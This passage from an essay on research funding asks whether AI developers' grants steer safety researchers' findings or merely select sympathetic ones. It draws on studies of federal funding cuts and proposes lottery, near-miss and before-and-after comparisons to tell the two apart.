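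These cuts resemble an experiment because they mostly had nothing to do with the individual researchers. The two groups had similar funding, patents and publications before the cuts. The effects were concentrated among people who had no recent grant to support them.

After a cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14%. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, so it replaced part of what they had lost. Their work changed as well:

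- They published about 15% fewer papers, and most of the missing papers were of the more basic and more cited kind.
- Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, from a base of about 0.23% a year.
- Their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80%.

Losing money could explain why researchers published fewer papers, but not why they produced more patents. Babina and colleagues think private funders' contracts are a better explanation. Companies often claim rights over results, while federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish them or start a business. Of the patents owned by private companies, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

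This is the strongest evidence here that a change of funder can change what the same people produce. However, the researchers lost money and changed funders at the same time, so it is unclear which change caused each effect. The private category in the study's tables can include non-profits, and the publication figures cover only biomedical journals. Most importantly, Babina and colleagues counted patents and papers but didn't measure whether anyone became more favorable to a company's products.

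It is also unclear whether private money draws researchers into industry jobs. An earlier version of *The Color of Money*, by Babina, He and colleagues, reported that researchers with a larger share of federal funding were less likely to join an established company, and that private funding had the opposite effect. The published version reports no consistent effect on such moves.

The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be the end of a public programme such as the Alignment Project, after which some grantees may turn to developers for funding. Few safety researchers take out patents, so a better measure would be whether they still release their code and data.

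### Tests for AI safety

Four comparisons could help separate selection from steering among researchers funded by AI developers.

| Test | What to compare | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost | All applicants' scores or rankings, and their later work |
| Lottery | Winners and losers of a random draw among qualified proposals | The list of qualified proposals, the result of the draw, and later work |
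| Before and after | The same researcher's work before and after a first grant, alongside similar researchers without one | Dates and sources of all funding, including credits, and dated work |
| Lost programme | Grantees' work before and after a programme ends unexpectedly | Names of grantees, planned end dates, replacement funding, and later work |

Thomas-Walters has proposed the near-miss comparison for fellowships, but the Swedish results show a weakness in it. Unsuccessful applicants there shifted their topics as much as successful ones, so a study of near misses alone would have found no steering of topics, even if the funding calls had influenced everyone who applied. To detect that influence, the study would also need a group of similar researchers who never applied. Mancuso and Broström found such a group in a database of published papers, which would work less well in AI safety,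 where some people publish mainly on blogs and forums.

A lottery is the cleanest way to control for selection. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, then a random draw decides which of the rest get money, so winners and losers should differ only by chance. IFP, an American policy institute, wants research agencies to have units that run randomised experiments on how they award grants. These units would need access to applications, review scores and publication records, with privacy protections, and the power to require trials. AI developers could give an outside team the same access.

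A lottery removes selection only among the applicants reviewers have shortlisted. If the reviewers have already rejected every critic, the lottery will show only how money affects sympathisers. Comparing the earlier work of shortlisted applicants with that of the applicants reviewers rejected would give some idea of how strong the selection was.

Small samples would also make steering hard to detect. Suppose the Alignment Project had chosen its 60 grantees at random from the 101 shortlisted applications, and each applicant had produced one finding. A study would have an 80% chance of detecting steering only if steering changed the share of favourable findings by about 28 percentage points. Detecting a five-point change, from 54% to 59%, would take roughly 1,500 findings each from funded and unfunded applicants. Even with a perfect lottery, one programme would be too small to detect that change,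 so several funders would have to pool their records over some years.

Both tests also mix up the effect of having money with the effect of having a developer's money. A joint fund could avoid this. If a developer and a philanthropy were both willing to pay for the same 50 proposals, they could assign each proposal to one funder at random and tell the researchers whose money it was. All 50 groups would have the same resources, so a later difference in findings between the developer's groups and the philanthropy's would be good evidence of steering by the developer. The two funders would need to offer the same contract, unless they also wanted to measure its effect.

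Comparing researchers' findings before and after a grant accounts for lasting differences in outlook, since these existed before the grant. But findings can also change for reasons unrelated to funding. If the share of a group's findings that are favourable rises from 54% to 59% after a grant, while that of similar unfunded researchers rises from 43% to 48%, the likely explanation is that safeguards have improved. Anyone making this comparison would also have to check whether the group's views were already changing before the grant, because researchers who have come to view a company more favourably are more likely to apply to it for funding.

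When funding ends unexpectedly, what researchers do next can help distinguish steering from selection. Those who studied a subject only for the money should drift away, while those the funder selected because they were already interested in it should carry on if they can afford to. There are signs of drift at the NIH. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found that winners of its targeted grants at first published papers close to the subject of the call but moved away from it after a few years.

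OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants would be a natural case to study, since the company disbanded the team behind them for reasons not obviously related to the grantees' findings. Someone with a full list of winners could check whether those who were new to weak-to-strong generalization are still working on it. If they are, the result would be hard to interpret, because the effects of steering can outlast the funding. A student who spent a year learning a method may keep using it out of habit, or because it turned out to be good.

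When studies test products, researchers can make another comparison without a funder's help. Oostrom (2024) assembled double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, some sponsored by the maker of one of the drugs and others by governments, other companies or universities. Researchers can use such a collection to compare trials of the same drug under different sponsors, which addresses the objection that companies back better drugs. AI researchers could likewise compare tests of the same version of a model under different funders. If the results differed by funder, they still wouldn't know whether the developer had picked lenient testers or made them lenient.

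### What a publication guarantee can't fix

A contract that guarantees free publication limits steering but not selection, because a sympathiser who is free to publish will publish what she would have published anyway. In the worked example with five points of steering, the gap was 16 points. If a better contract removed all the steering, which is optimistic, the gap would fall to 11. If the company instead kept its old contract and funded ten sympathisers and ten critics, the gap would fall to 5. The contract would matter more with different numbers, so it helps to know how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from steering before deciding what to reform.

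Holman and Bruner likewise argue that a set of guidelines for accepting company money would not have prevented the heart-drug disaster, even if followed perfectly. The guidelines call for freedom to publish, protection for whistleblowers, several sources of funding and independent oversight. But in this case, they say, nobody was suppressing results and the regulator was supervising throughout.

Reducing selection means changing who picks the recipients, or funding the methods that companies neglect. A regulator can also require everyone to use the same method. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann argues that drug approval rules restrain companies' influence by reducing the variety of methods they can choose from. If regulators had demanded evidence on survival, companies would have gained nothing by favouring researchers who measured heartbeats. But the required method can be the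 wrong one. AI models change so quickly that a compulsory safety test might be out of date within a year, and researchers with unusual methods are often the people who notice that it is.

Adding independent money can make selection worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their simulation and had it support the most productive researchers. Some of them were productive because the company had paid for extra trials, so the public money amplified the company's choices. The group reached the right answer much more often when the public funder ignored company-funded work in deciding whom to support.

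That rule would be hard to apply in AI safety, where a young researcher's only published paper may come from a company fellowship. Ignoring that paper would punish researchers for taking the training available to them. A public fund could instead ask applicants for their two or three best papers and judge those on their methods. Applicants would then gain no advantage from having a longer publication list because of a developer's money.
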